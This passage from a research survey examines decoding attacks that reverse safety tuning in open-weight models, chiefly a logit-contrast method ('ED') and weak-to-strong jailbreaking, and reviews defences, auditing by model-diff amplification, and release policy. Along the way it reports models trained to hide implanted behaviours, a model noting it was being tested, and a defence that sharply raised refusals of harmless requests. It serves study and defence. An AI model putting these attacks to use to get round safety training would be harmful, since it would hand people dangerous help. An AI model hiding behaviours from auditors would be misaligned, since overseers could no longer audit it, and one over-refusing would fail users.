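That pattern could make the difference between the two versions an unusually clean safety signal, because it would include little of the change in chat style that dilutes the signal in an ordinary base and chat pair. However, the earlier version is already a reasoning model, not a base model in the usual sense.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, states a decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to more than 90%. The trained model's divergence from the untrained model, given the same prompt, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The researchers could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision.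 The tuning extends beyond an opening refusal, but a contrast attack might still need to reverse only a short stretch of text.

Published tests of these methods cover prefilling, inserted text, prompt attacks and sampling settings. None appears to include ED or weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The nearest evidence comes from other defences. ED still worked on a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, and Lu and colleagues' modified weak-to-strong rule had some success on the heavily safety-tuned gpt-oss-120b. A direct test would be fairly simple because Qi and colleagues' deepened model has the same vocabulary and public base model as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Running ED on both at several contrast strengths, with the base model alone as a baseline, would show whether the added depth protects the model or gives the attacker more to reverse.

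## The same calculation used for safety and auditing

The arithmetic behind ED works for any two models with the same vocabulary. A program takes the logits of a first model and adds α times the amount by which they exceed the logits of a second:

combined logit = first + α × (first − second)

This exaggerates whatever separates the first model from the second, so the choice of models determines whether the result is harmful.

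| Purpose | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| ED | Base model | Aligned model |
| Generating less toxic proteins | Original protein model | Copy fine-tuned toward toxic proteins |
| Defending a chat model | Aligned model | Base model |
| Auditing a fine-tuned model | Model after fine-tuning | Model before fine-tuning |

*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026), the source of the protein example, uses the ED formula unchanged, with the toxic copy in place of the aligned model, so generation moves away from toxicity. The methods in the last two rows swap ED's two roles and go past the tuned model, to λ = 1 + α on the line described earlier. This further push may make a model safer still if tuning made it safer, and it makes any fault that fine-tuning introduced easier to find.

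### Penalizing tokens that the base model favors

Bach and colleagues turned the contrast into a defence for aligned models. At each step, their program finds the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. It then lowers the aligned model's logit for each of these tokens by

penalty = α × (base logit − aligned logit)

and leaves all other logits alone. In the earlier "Sorry" and "Sure" example, only "Sure" gets a penalty, because the base model gives it 0.5 and the aligned model 0.1. At α = 1, with log-probabilities as the logits, its weight falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × (0.1/0.5) = 0.02. After rescaling, its probability is about 2.2%.

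The team tested the defence in 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against prefilling attacks that write the first four tokens of a harmful answer. It cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. By the fifth token, the chance to open with a refusal has passed, so the defence must rely on the smaller differences that remain between the two models. The penalty enlarges these differences. With it, KL divergence from the base model rose from about 1.8 to 10.0 early in the response, and from 0.5 to 6.0 later on.

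The defence changed scores by less than one point on seven of the nine other benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the score on ToxiGen, used here as a test of general performance, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. But most of the nine benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers, so they are a poor test of whether long responses still read well. This matters because most of the tokens that the defence penalizes are punctuation, formatting and ordinary words.

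The operator also has to keep both models loaded and run both at every token. Bach and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to large-scale use, and went on to train the same correction into the weights.

### Contrasting two prompts in one model

A defender can avoid the second model by running one model under two prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, call their version adversarial contrastive decoding. One prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other encourages it to comply with every request. Both are "soft prompts", lists of numbers that take the place of word embeddings at the model's input. Training adjusts these numbers but not the model's weights, and takes a few minutes of GPU time and 600 example responses.

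During generation, the program subtracts α times the logits under the compliant prompt from the logits under the safe prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful queries from each of five collections. The table gives the share of harmless responses for four of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Safe prompt alone (%) | Contrast with a handwritten hostile prompt (%) | Contrast between learned prompts (%) |
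|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 41.6 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, uncensored | 50.4 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 92.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average of all seven | 71.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

Most of the gain came from simply contrasting prompts, and learning the prompts added another 8 points. The method helped weakly aligned models most. Llama-2-chat 7B already gave harmless responses to at least 98% of the queries, so it had almost no room to improve.

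The starting distribution also has to be fairly safe. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the safe prompt with no prompt, but still subtracted the learned compliant prompt, the uncensored Llama-2 model gave harmless responses only 15% to 19% of the time. They attribute this to weak contrast, since the model is unsafe with or without the compliant prompt.

As with ED, too large an α is counterproductive. The share of harmless responses rose with α and then fell, and the team recommends 0.4 or 0.5. Their formula gives the safe logits a weight of 1 instead of the general formula's 1 + α. Where the two prompts produce the same logits, the formula multiplies them by (1 − α), which is equivalent to raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the temperature doubles, and as α approaches 1 all tokens become equally likely. The higher temperature makes little difference if the program always takes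 the top token, but it can damage sampled text.

Helpfulness changed little on average. ChatGPT compared the models' responses to 100 ordinary instructions with an older OpenAI model's responses. The win rate of Guanaco 7B, an open chat model, fell from 92% to 85%, while those of the two uncensored Llama models stayed level or rose by a point. Guanaco's drop could be partly chance, since the test used only 100 instructions.

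### Borrowing safety from another model family

Fine-tuning a model for a specialty such as medicine or finance often weakens its refusals. A small safe model could correct this, but it may come from another model family and use a different vocabulary. ALIGNBEAM, a method from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), translates between the two vocabularies during generation.

At each step, the program takes the safe model's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text, and splits that text with the specialist's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the program averages the probabilities that the two models give it. By default, it drops the other tokens, which are about 12% of the total when the models come from different families. Unlike ED, this average doesn't push beyond either model.

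The program mixes the models only for the first few tokens, usually six, then the specialist continues alone. In the standard setting, the program writes three candidate responses and a small judge model picks the safest. The short mixing period relies on safety tuning being shallow, and one experiment supports this choice. On base Llama-3.1-8B, mixing the first three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%, and mixing more added little. However, a mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens, because after six it opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

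Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model for five larger models. The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard HarmBench requests. Refusals were identified using a list of refusal phrases, but the benchmarks' own judges also rated most of the responses safe. On WildJailbreak, which contains longer and more elaborate attacks, the average rate rose only 1.5 points, to 21.0%, and the finance model refused less often than before.

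The main drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests. On XSTest, which checks for this, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Accuracy on tests of mathematics and medicine fell by only 0.4 points, but the team measured this with one candidate response and the safety gains with three. Using one candidate takes about twice the usual computation, and using three takes about five times as much.

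A much simpler method did about as well as ALIGNBEAM. With a fixed opening forced onto its responses, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% for ALIGNBEAM, and 82.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 79.6%. ALIGNBEAM did slightly better on two sets of harmless requests, refusing 22.3% and 26.0%, compared with 23.7% and 29.0% for the simpler method.

### Choosing the response least like the base model's

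The difference between a tuned model and its base can also help choose among finished responses. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning about safety. These models' next-token distributions were closer to the base model's when they gave unsafe responses than when they gave safe ones.

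The team therefore generated eight responses to each request and kept the one least like the base model. When they measured the difference with KL divergence, attack success fell by 17% to 32%, depending on the benchmark, but performance fell by 29.8% on GSM8K and 36.4% on MMLU. Comparing the two models' activations at the end of the response worked better. Attack success fell by 28% to 35%, while performance fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU. Many operators would find this loss too high, though the abstract describes it as minimal.

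### Whom these defences protect

All of these defences run in the program that generates or selects the text, so they protect only a system whose operator controls decoding. A company that hosts a model can run the extra calculation on every request, and its users can't turn it off. But someone who downloads the weights runs their own program and can leave the calculation out. An attacker using ED has already replaced the decoding rule, so publishing a model with one of these defences would not stop the attack.

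### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Auditors look for behavior that a model's developers didn't intend, but an ordinary test will probably miss behavior that appears once in 10,000 responses. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025) proposed using the contrast to make such behavior more common, with the fine-tuned model as the first model and its earlier version as the second. The method is now also called logit diff amplification.

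Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. To test for emergent misalignment, which is misbehavior in situations unrelated to the training data, the team gave the model a prompt from a user who was fed up with their husband. About 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful with normal sampling, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. An auditor who read 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one with normal sampling and a 97% chance with amplification.

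A language model classified the responses as harmful or not, using a loose standard. One published example only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The responses were still readable at this strength, but the right α varies greatly. Another experiment used α = 20 because the two models were only a few training steps apart and their logits were very similar.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the method to compare it with an earlier training snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4, in invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). Amplification made the model's output mention more often, and sooner, that it was probably in a test. In one scenario, only the amplified model's output mentioned this. Anthropic suggests that the normal model may represent the possibility of a test without putting it into words. Amplification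 also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong, probably a side effect of training it to flatter people less.

### Reading the difference without generating text

Amplified sampling can fail when a token linked to a hidden behavior is so unlikely that an α large enough to produce it also makes the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) avoids this problem by never sampling from the amplified model. It runs both models on ordinary web text, records the tokens at each position whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, and counts which tokens are recorded most often. A thousand text samples, with 30 positions in each and 100 tokens recorded per position, are usually enough.

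They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 implanted false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which further training had taught it to hide. The resulting list included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The list also depends on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish responses.

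An auditor still has to work out the behavior from these tokens. "Scala" and "Swift" point to programming languages, but they don't reveal that the beliefs are about parentheses in one and a particular operator in the other. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to beliefs they already knew, which is easier than a real audit. In a separate test, they gave the list of tokens to an AI agent that didn't know what a model had been fine-tuned on. The agent identified the subject better with the list than with an earlier method based on activations, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

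*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, returns to generating text with "adversarial decoding", which amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference model. This brings out relevant tokens that normal sampling would almost never choose. The tests used the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit to it. Adversarial decoding performed as well as a second new method, which analyzes the changes in the weights. The weight-based method clearly improved on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped with models trained on example conversations.

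Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model. This could help outside auditors, because developers don't always release the base model.

### Why an amplified rate is not the normal rate

Amplification can show that fine-tuning made a behavior more likely, but not how often the behavior occurs in normal use. Goodfire warns that its method overestimates frequency, as it did in an experiment that tested a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on a single mildly harmful request during a stage of reinforcement learning. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 normal samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but exaggerated its size.

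We can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the exaggeration depends on how much fine-tuning changed the behavior. In an invented example, each response either shows a fault or doesn't, and fine-tuning raises the fault's frequency from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 in model A, and from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 100,000 in model B. At α = 1, both amplified models show the fault about 4.8% of the time, although without amplification it is 100 times more common in model A.

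To recover the normal rate, an auditor also needs to know how quickly the rate changes with α. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measured this for Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusals removed. They mixed the two models' logits in various proportions and counted how often each mixture complied with harmful requests. Below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the mixture approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than normal sampling to identify which requests the original would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. This tests how well the method ranks requests, and ranking them is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

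Another approach, importance sampling, draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful one by how much less likely it is under the original model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method than with normal sampling.

Both approaches can miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's article gave an example in which the original model calls users "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Extending the line finds only "numbskull" and underestimates the total rate of insults by a factor of 11.

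Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the same contrast as ED, and cite it as such. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then reversed the change until insecure code became common. A scan that needs no labels uses KL divergence to choose a suitable strength, α*. The team then labels about 1,000 responses at that strength. For each failure, the program calculates how quickly that response's log-probability rises with α. The average over the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate, and the rate at any other strength β is then approximately

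rate(β) = rate(α*) × exp((β − α*) × slope)

On this scale, the base model is at 0 and the fine-tuned model is at −1. If 10% of responses fail at α* = 4 and the slope is 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is 0.1 × exp(−7.5), or about 1 in 18,000.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, some of which were below 1 in 10,000. On longer programs, the two largest errors were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same responses was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the amplified model rarely wrote the same faulty programs as the fine-tuned model. In one such case, its estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the slope method's was 31% too high. These tests cover one model and short pieces of code, so the method's accuracy on harmful answers in ordinary conversation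 is unknown.

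## Training defences and release decisions

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control how other people generate text with it, so any lasting protection has to come from how the developer trains the model or what it chooses to release. Most research on protecting open weights aims for a model that still refuses harmful requests after an attacker has fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

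### Why protected weights don't stop ED

Making an aligned model resist fine-tuning does not in itself protect it against ED, which uses only the next-token probabilities of the aligned model and its base and never changes any weights. If two versions of the aligned model give the same probabilities to every token, but only one resists fine-tuning, ED produces the same text with either version.

A training defence can affect ED only by changing what one of the models outputs. Changing the aligned model may not be enough, since ED takes most of its text from the base model. An attacker can also keep using an older version of the aligned model, because a developer can't recall weights already downloaded.

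Defences against fine-tuning are weak even against the attacks they were designed for. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences, including circuit breakers. They tried 40 settings of each attack to find the most harmful result. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst harmfulness score the most, but only from 0.88 to about 0.76. It also cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 45% to about 18%.

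The team then applied seven defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, and none reliably withstood the attacks. Adjusting a defence's settings sometimes helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. In the best case, the harm score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack still produced harm scores of at least 0.82 against every adjusted defence. This difference may help explain why papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred.

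None of TamperBench's nine attacks combines the outputs of two models, so a good result on TamperBench would not be evidence of resistance to ED. More generally, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards of this kind leave the model's harmful knowledge accessible.

### Training against harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues tried a simple defence against their own weak-to-strong attack. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training, to make harmful answers less likely. They ran 100 steps on Llama-2-chat 13B, with 200 harmful requests and answers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell only slightly, from 32.2% to 31.5%, with one worked example in the prompt.

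The defence lowered the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for the searches over sampling settings, but by only 5 to 10 points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The 20% reduction in attack success stated in the paper's introduction does not match the result for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. If that attack started from the success rate of about 99% reported elsewhere in the paper, it still worked around nine times out of ten against the defence.

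The formula suggests why the defence had so little effect. In the earlier example, the large aligned model gave "Sure" odds of 1 to 49, and the fine-tuned small model's odds were 891 times those of the small aligned model. At γ = 1.5, the attack multiplies the large model's odds by 891^1.5, or about 26,600, raising the probability of "Sure" to 99.8%. If the defence made the large model's odds ten times lower, the attack would still raise the probability to 98.2%, because the defence doesn't change the two small models.

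Gradient ascent on the aligned model could make ED more effective, as stronger refusal training does in theory. Its effect on ED with real models is unknown because Zhao and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attack and the sampling searches.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using ED to produce harmful examples for safety training. This might make the aligned model refuse more reliably in ordinary use. But the new training would also add to the difference between the aligned model and its base, which ED could again reverse.

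### Strategic deflection

An attacker who controls token probabilities can easily suppress refusals, because they use a small set of familiar phrases. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains models to answer a harmless question on the same topic when an attack forces them to sound willing. For example, a model asked for ways to steal from a museum describes how museums protect their collections.

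The training data came from the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4o rewrote each request as a harmless question. Mistral-7B-Instruct then wrote a safe answer to the harmless question and a harmful answer to the original request. Both answers started with the same agreeable phrase, and 34 such phrases gave 3,400 pairs of answers.

They trained on these pairs with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself. For each pair, it minimizes

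−ln σ(β ln π(safe) − β ln π(harmful)) − λ ln π(safe)

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β and λ are positive constants. The first term gets smaller as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. Since the two answers share an opening, its probability cancels, and the term trains only the text that follows, which ordinary safety tuning tends to neglect.

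The second term rewards the whole safe answer, including its agreeable opening. This may be why Llama-3.2-Instruct's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 95.8% to 85.6% after training. Even so, none of its answers to these requests were harmful.

The test attack forces the model to begin its response agreeably and makes a fixed list of refusal words less likely. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

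| Model | Plain request: before training (%) | Plain request: after (%) | Attack: before training (%) | Attack: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 92.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Instruct 3B | 6.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 36.2 | 0.4 | 94.7 | 13.1 |

Deflection worked better than the deeper safety tuning of Qi and colleagues, which reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-2-chat only to 59.4%. That method trains a model to return to a refusal, but an attacker can prevent this by continuing to suppress refusal words. Scores on four tests of general ability changed little, although each test had only 100 questions.

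The result depends heavily on the training method. When the team used DPO on the same data, the attack still succeeded against Llama-3.2-Instruct 72.6% of the time. DPO has no equivalent of the second term, but the paper doesn't test whether this explains the gap.

Rachidy and colleagues did not test ED or weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and there is reason to expect different results. Their attack changes the scores of a fixed list of words and leaves the rest of the output to the defended model. ED compares the aligned model with its base at every token. If training has made the harmless continuation more likely, ED lowers its probability, just as it does for a refusal.

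Deflection is more likely to work against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, for the same reason that deeper safety tuning is. Two small models that never learned to deflect would do little to stop the large model from deflecting.

### Removing knowledge from the pre-training data

ED can only choose among continuations that its models can already generate, so a more basic defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model. The developer removes the relevant text before pre-training, and the aligned model built from that base model then lacks the knowledge too.

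ED can reverse a refusal, but it can't supply facts that neither the base model nor the safety-tuned model has learned. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps, with four plausible options at each. If both models have learned the procedure and give the right option a probability of 0.9 at every step, each gets all ten right 35% of the time. If neither has learned it and both give every option a probability of 0.25, each gets all ten right about once in a million attempts. If safety tuning hasn't changed these probabilities, ED doesn't change them either.

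The main evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on potentially dangerous biology. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then chose which of these to remove from the last stage of training. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

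The effect was measured with biology questions that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

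The fine-tuning attack still took little compute in absolute terms, at about 17 hours on two GPUs per run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer. They think collecting good training data would be harder. The dataset used in their attack, together with related datasets and tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

#### What filtering leaves exposed

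A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An attacker using ED could also put documents in the prompt, but someone who already has the right documents gains less from the model because they could read the documents themselves.

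Filtering training data also appears to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for toxicity or a willingness to comply, which require no precise knowledge.

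This distinction matters for ED because its measured harmful rates include hostile text that requires no specialist knowledge, and removing dangerous biology from the training data would not prevent such text. Filtering should work best against competent help with a technical crime, which is the more serious risk.

#### Newer methods

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Dangerous information can appear in a few words of an otherwise harmless page, which a document filter must keep or discard whole. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

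With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because developers would want to use them on much larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

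Rathi and Radford tested the common objection that a model must understand dangerous material in order to refuse requests about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably more refusals of ordinary requests. The model with medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training. ED could still reverse the refusals, but the base model would contain little medical knowledge.

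Any filter will miss some of the dangerous text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes reserving part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled as being on that subject changes only the reserved part, which the developer can later remove. Unlabeled text on the subject also changed mainly the reserved part, so the method removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when some of the labels were wrong.

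*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses gradient ascent, but during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the main training data and, between ordinary training steps, trained the model to predict medical text badly. To restore a 1-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' small gains suggests that suppression may work better before a model has learned the material, although the two experiments measure different things.

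The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences for open models. It warns that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities, and recommends combining filtering with other protections.

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford tested an attack that contrasts two models, so the case for filtering as a defence against ED rests on the mathematics and the fine-tuning results. Researchers could test it directly with the models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same safety tuning, run ED on each model and its tuned version, and compare the answers to technical questions.

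### Withholding the base model

A developer can also make ED harder by publishing only the aligned model. The attacker then has to find another base model with the same vocabulary, such as an earlier release from the same family. Such a substitute could plausibly work, since ED has worked on pairs mixed across families.

But if an attacker substitutes an older or smaller base model and it supplies most of the text, the output should have roughly that model's knowledge. Withholding a new model's base therefore reduces the risk from ED if the new model is much more capable than any available base model that shares its vocabulary.

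Changing a model's vocabulary would stop attackers from using older base models in the standard version of the attack. This protection may not last, because Hayase and colleagues' byte-level method can already combine models with different vocabularies for harmless purposes.

To protect against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, a developer would also have to withhold the small base models in the same family. Even this would stop only the training-free variant, because an attacker can fine-tune a small aligned model to serve as the unsafe model.

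Someone who has only the aligned model can also do about as much damage through ordinary fine-tuning as someone who has the base model. Hossain and colleagues attacked both versions of several models. For Qwen3-4B, the average harm score was 0.84 for the base version and 0.76 for the aligned version, but the worst scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.85. For Llama 3, the aligned versions usually became slightly more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

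Major developers have often published both the base and aligned versions of a model. The models in TamperBench include base versions of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, which came out between 2023 and 2025. A developer can decide separately for each model, and even for each size, so these releases don't show what the same companies will do with their most capable models.

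Withholding the base model also hinders safety research. Several of the defences and auditing methods described earlier need its probabilities, so outsiders could no longer use them in their usual form.

### Hiding token probabilities

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep both the weights and the token probabilities private, which isn't possible with open weights. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice for hosted models as a balance between transparency and the risk of misuse. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that hiding token probabilities reduces a hosted model's exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

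### The dispute over open release

Zhou and colleagues conclude that ED is a reason to reconsider releasing language models openly, even after safety tuning. When Meta released Llama 2, it argued that open release would benefit society if done safely. Zhou and colleagues reply that safety tuning can't guarantee a safe release, because publishing a strong base model together with its safety-tuned version lets an attacker combine them into a harmful one. The attack also requires no training, so it is easy to share.

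The opposing argument is that ED adds little to what an attacker can already do with the same files, which is to prompt the base model directly or fine-tune the aligned one. When the prompt included a few harmful examples, the base model's responses were about as harmful as those produced by ordinary ED. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, direct fine-tuning of three 13-billion-parameter chat models had success rates of 93.7% to 97.9% on AdvBench.

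Fine-tuning is also more convenient in the long run, because the attacker trains once and then runs a single model, whereas ED needs two full-size models for every response. Zhao and colleagues' main practical argument for their own attack is that fine-tuning a very large model takes considerable resources. But Hossain and colleagues raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's harm score to 0.93 by training a small set of added parameters on only 64 examples, so the advantage of avoiding fine-tuning may be modest.

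The published evidence supports the opposing case about ED itself. ED adds measurable harm, but attackers have other methods that are at least as effective and often easier to use. A developer that already accepts the risks of prompting and fine-tuning has little reason to change its release decision because of ED.

This does not show that open release is safe, because the argument only compares ED with other attacks on models that are already public. A developer deciding whether to publish a more capable model has to compare publishing it with keeping it private, which means considering the combined risk from all of these attacks. The ease of fine-tuning makes ED less important, but it also supports Zhou and colleagues' broader point that safety tuning is a poor basis for that decision.

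Restricting open models would also sacrifice their benefits, among which O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency, independent research and a wider distribution of power over the technology. Zhao and colleagues, who found an attack as serious as ED, still support open models and argue that public discussion of weaknesses will strengthen the models.

The two sides could agree that, instead of testing whether a model refuses, it is more useful to measure how much it can help with serious crimes. Before release, a developer can test the base model with a well-made prompt and the aligned model after harmful fine-tuning. If neither gives substantial help, reversing the safety tuning with ED is unlikely to produce it. If either does, the developer would have to remove the knowledge from the training data or keep the weights private, because better refusals won't solve the problem.
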